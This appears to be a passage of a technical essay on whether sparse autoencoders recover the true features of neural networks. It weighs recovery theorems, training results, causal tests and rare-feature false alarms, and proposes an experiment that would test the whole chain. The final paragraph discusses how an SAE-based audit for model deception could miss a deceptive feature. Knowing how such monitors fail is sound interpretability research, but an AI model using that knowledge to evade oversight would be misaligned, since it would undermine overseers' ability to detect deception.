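Comparing models gives some indirect evidence, because a feature of the data should appear in more than one of them. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,072 latents for two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia. About 11,000 latents (8%) had a counterpart in the other SAE with an activity correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) did at a threshold of 0.5. This overlap fits link 2, but the experiments on random transformers showed that an SAE can also pick up structure in the text that the network never learned to represent.

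Link 2 would be refuted for a labelled property if the activations carried no information about it. A failed linear classifier doesn't show this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates that when two independent on/off features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance. A ReLU readout explains nearly all of it if the features are rare enough.

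### Whether the theorem's conditions hold (link 3)

The conditions of the recovery theorems are precise enough to check. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs among the latents of their largest SAE for Google's model, including "Jazz" and "John Coltrane". If those latents are true features, condition H3, which requires low co-occurrence, is false for that model. Their own theorem on nested features allows such pairs, but it guarantees only that the SAE recovers when the latents fire, and not their directions.

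One can also count, without training an SAE, how often labelled properties occur together in ordinary text. If link 2 holds for two properties and one always occurs with the other, H3 fails.

The conditions also depend on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of encoder suits data with a particular geometry. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent turns on everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. TopK latents compete with one another, so each covers a range of angles instead. This is why TopK could detect m₃ in the earlier example of three atoms in a plane and a ReLU encoder could not. But TopK activates the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts may need more dimensions than others.

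A companion article, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, describes tests on artificial clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU latents did badly at picking out a cluster that no flat boundary separated from the others. TopK reconstructed clusters poorly when they had more dimensions than k. Hindupur and colleagues found related limitations when they applied SAEs to a small language model trained on formal languages and to an image model. They conclude that there may be no single best SAE for all data.

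They propose an alternative called SpaDE, which measures the distance from the activation vector to a set of learned points and converts these distances into latent values that sum to 1. SpaDE isolated both kinds of cluster, but it also makes assumptions. An ordinary SAE can represent a single feature that varies in strength with one latent, while SpaDE needs at least two, because a single latent would always equal 1. The concepts in these tests are also clusters of activation vectors, not directions that add together, so an SAE could fail to isolate a cluster and still recover the columns of D. The argument is right that a theorem about "SAEs" in general would be too vague, so link 3 needs a separate statement for each encoder. A concept's absence from one SAE may also be due more to the encoder than to the network.

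### Whether training finds the right directions (link 4)

The training theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* comes closest to proving link 4, but it assumes that latents don't affect one another and requires an enormous number of them. Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem applies to any dictionary with nearly optimal error, but it doesn't show that training produces such a dictionary.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026, *Sparse Transformer*) built a five-layer language model in which link 1 holds exactly. They trained it on short children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time, so each layer of neurons adds up at most 8 vectors from a known list. They then trained a TopK SAE on the output of the middle layer, with the right number of latents and the right k.

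The average cosine similarity between each known vector and its most similar decoder column was 0.465, whereas random columns in this 256-dimensional space would reach about 0.24. Other SAE versions and values of k gave 0.365 to 0.469. A shortage of dimensions probably doesn't explain the low similarity, because Guo and colleagues' estimate of the number needed, E log(n/E), is only about 55 here, ignoring the constant. But the result doesn't show whether link 3 or link 4 failed. Some known vectors may be nearly parallel, and some neurons may fire too rarely for the SAE to learn them.

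A transcoder with the same number of latents reached 0.709. Its task was harder because it had to predict the layer's output from its input, but it also had information about what causes each neuron to fire. Link 4 may therefore be easier to prove for transcoders than for SAEs.

Training also depends on the scale of the activations, which the identifiability theorems do not cover. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, generated data from 16 directions in 8 dimensions, with two active at a time. An SAE trained on the original data recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.84. They then rescaled the dimensions by different factors, the largest 100 times the smallest, and trained again. After they mapped the learned directions back to the original scale, the similarity was 0.50.

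Rescaling loses no information and preserves linear independence, so Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies equally to both versions of the data. The difference arises because an SAE minimizes squared error, so a factor of 100 in scale becomes a factor of 10,000 in the loss, and training neglects the weakly scaled dimensions. A theorem for link 4 therefore has to specify the scale of the activations, and researchers don't know which scale is right for a language model.

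If two training runs on a real model disagree, link 4 fails for at least one of them. Paulo and Belrose found such disagreement between the full dictionaries they studied. The link could still hold for common features or in larger SAEs. Among latents that detect words beginning with "a", or with "a" and a given second letter, Peng and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. That suggests less mixing in the larger SAE, although it also had twice as many active latents.

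### Whether the network uses the latent (link 5)

End-to-end training comes closest to link 5, but matching the output with all the latents together doesn't show that each latent has the right effect.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) compared recovery with use in a network that compresses 32 features into 8 neurons and then reconstructs them. The trained network represented 22 features and dropped the 10 least important. For each of the 22, a TopK SAE with 128 latents had a decoder column whose absolute cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.90. But for two of them, the matched latent never turned on when the feature appeared alone. In a worse SAE, this happened for 3 of the 18 recovered features.

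In all five cases, two features pointed in opposite directions and shared one matched latent. Latents can't be negative, so the latent responded to only one of the two. When Bal set one such latent to a negative value, the other feature's output rose by 310 times the average change in the remaining outputs. Someone steering the network with this latent would conclude that it worked, even though it would never respond to that other feature during monitoring. Taking the sign of the cosine similarity into account would have ruled out these matches. They therefore reveal a flaw in a common way of scoring SAEs, and don't show that a correctly recovered latent can be idle.

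Bal also tried a version of the test on GPT-2, with 83 concepts and a looser threshold of 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a match, and one of the 7 matching latents never fired on texts about its concept. Bal estimated each concept's direction from only eight texts with the concept and eight without, so poor estimates may partly explain the low number of matches.

In a better test on a real model, a researcher would edit a text so that it gains or loses a property, and record how the model's predictions change. The researcher would then make the corresponding change by altering only the latent. If the two changes in the predictions differ from each other by much more than the effects of two equivalent text edits do, link 5 fails for that latent. A change of the same size in a random direction would show how much of any agreement is due to chance.

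### Small errors and rare features

Even if someone proved all five links, each would probably hold only approximately, and the errors could add up. Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.95 between the direction an atom produces and the true column, between the true column and the latent, and between the latent and the direction the network uses. Each step is an angle of about 18°. If the errors are unrelated, the similarity between the first direction and the last is typically about 0.86, but in the worst case the angles add up and the similarity is 0.58.

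Rare features are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a feature is present on 1 token in 100,000. Its latent always fires when the feature is present, and fires by mistake on 1 in 10,000 of the other tokens. Among 10 million tokens, there are 100 real occurrences and about 1,000 false alarms, so the latent is right only 100/1,100, or about 9%, of the times it fires. In general, the share of correct firings is

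pr / (pr + (1 − p)q),

where p is the feature's frequency, r is the share of occurrences the latent detects and q is the false alarm rate. To be right 90% of the time in this example, the latent would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 900,000. On a test set with equal numbers of examples with and without the feature, the original latent would look almost perfect, because 99.99% of its firings would be correct.

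The false alarms also add up across the dictionary. If each of 100,000 latents has a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, an average of 10 latents fire by mistake per token. Raising the threshold for counting a latent as active would remove some of these false alarms but also miss weak occurrences of features.

A theorem that holds "with high probability" therefore isn't enough. In the training theorems, the phrase usually refers to the random starting weights or sample of training data, not to how often a latent fires correctly. Bounds on the average error are also too weak. Suppose a typical activation vector consists of 20 equally strong features at right angles. A feature present on 1 token in 100,000 then accounts for 0.00005% of the average squared length, so an SAE with an error of 1% could leave out 20,000 such features.

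Peng and colleagues' recovery theorem deals with frequency directly, but it covers a feature only if that feature's frequency exceeds the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. If a million of those each appear on one token in a billion, their frequencies add up to 1 in 1,000, so the theorem doesn't cover our feature. SAE users need a bound on false alarms and misses for each feature, relative to that feature's frequency.

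### An experiment that would test the whole chain

With artificial data, one could measure every link in the same network. One could generate inputs from 2,000 orthogonal atoms, with about 10 active at a time, and train a network with one hidden layer of 400 ReLU neurons. By the same rough estimate as before, 53 dimensions would be enough for this many features, so the layer should have room for all of them.

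The network would predict 750 yes/no labels, each depending on its own pair of atoms. For half the labels, the answer is "yes" if either atom is present, so the network can merge the two. For the rest, the answer is "yes" only if the first atom is present without the second, so the network has to distinguish them. The remaining 500 atoms affect no label. The first run would use independent, equally common atoms. Later runs would add uneven frequencies (down to 1 in 100,000), correlations and nesting, one at a time, so that any failure has an identifiable cause.

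| Link | Measurement | Result that would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Predict the activations from the atoms' strengths and from simple functions of pairs of atoms, using a limited number of columns. | A large error remains, especially on inputs with rare atoms. |
| 3 | Compute the overlaps and co-occurrence of the columns found in this way. | They exceed the limits in the recovery theorems. |
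| 4 | Train SAEs from random weights and from the known columns. | The latents point in the wrong directions or fire at the wrong times. |
| 5 | Change an atom in the input, make the matching change through its latent, and compare the outputs. | The outputs differ, or the latent for an irrelevant atom has an effect. |

Training the SAE from both the known columns and random weights helps explain a failure of link 4. If the latents move away from the known columns when they start there, the objective favors the wrong directions. If they stay there but training from random weights ends up elsewhere, the objective may be fine, but training from random weights doesn't find the solution.

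For link 4, one could adapt the two scores that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use on artificial data, one for the directions of the decoder columns and one for when the latents fire. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes it, the first score ignores sign, but given Bal's results it would have to account for sign. Both scores should also be reported separately for common and rare atoms, because an overall average could hide the failures that matter most.

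Researchers have done parts of this. Bal trained a network with fewer neurons than features, fitted SAEs and intervened on the latents. But that network had a linear hidden layer and was trained to reproduce its inputs, so links 1 and 2 held by design. Liu and colleagues tested whether known features could be recovered from artificial activations, with no prediction task.

In the *Sparse Transformer* study, Korznikov and colleagues trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse neurons of the middle layer. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each ordinary neuron's activity. Each ordinary neuron's weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with a weighted average of the sparse neurons' weights, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. The trained layer therefore has fewer neurons than features, and the features are known and come from real text. Fitting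 SAEs to this layer and checking whether they recover the original 8,192 sparse neurons would test links 3 and 4 on more realistic data than any artificial set of atoms.

### Could usefulness replace a proof?

Many researchers would say that SAEs don't need this kind of justification, because we can judge them by what they help people do. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the most careful version of this argument in *Position*. They accept that SAEs often do worse than simpler methods when the user already knows which concept to look for. For example, across 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations. But they argue that SAEs are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

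In one application, researchers used an SAE to find out what makes people engage with news headlines, and got candidate concepts, such as protests, from its latents. They can then label the headlines for protests directly and check whether the correlation is real. This check doesn't use the latent, so it doesn't matter much if the latent missed some headlines or fired on the wrong ones. Detection and steering lack this safeguard because they rely on the latent itself.

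This is a good reason to use SAEs without a recovery theorem, provided that the check is independent. With thousands of latents, some will correlate with the outcome by chance, so the check needs fresh data. Claims about the network itself also need interventions. In another example, a model wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active after the first line, before the model began the second. The researchers intervened on the model to confirm that it was planning the rhyme. In effect, they tested link 5 for a few latents instead of proving it for all of them.

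*Interpretability as Compression* proposes a different standard, by which the best SAE gives the shortest accurate description of the activations. It estimates that an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 numbers directly at 8 bits each would take 6,144 bits, and giving every activation vector its own latent would take 13,993. The comparison is biased toward the SAE because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance, while the alternatives are treated as exact.

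This standard doesn't require true features to exist, and it avoids some pointless splitting, because an extra latent for "A and B together" shortens the description only if A and B are strongly correlated. But the shortest description of a layer's activations needn't use the units that later layers use, as the earlier example of colored shapes showed. So description length can help researchers choose between SAEs, but it can't establish link 5.

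Neither standard is enough to conclude that a feature is absent. Suppose an auditor inspects every active latent while a model answers a question, finds none related to deception, and concludes that the model isn't being deceptive. The auditor has no discovered concept to check afterwards, and the SAE's success at finding other concepts doesn't show how often it misses this one. The conclusion depends on the SAE having a latent for deception that fires nearly every time the feature is present. Links 1 to 4 would have to guarantee this, with a stated miss rate for rare features.
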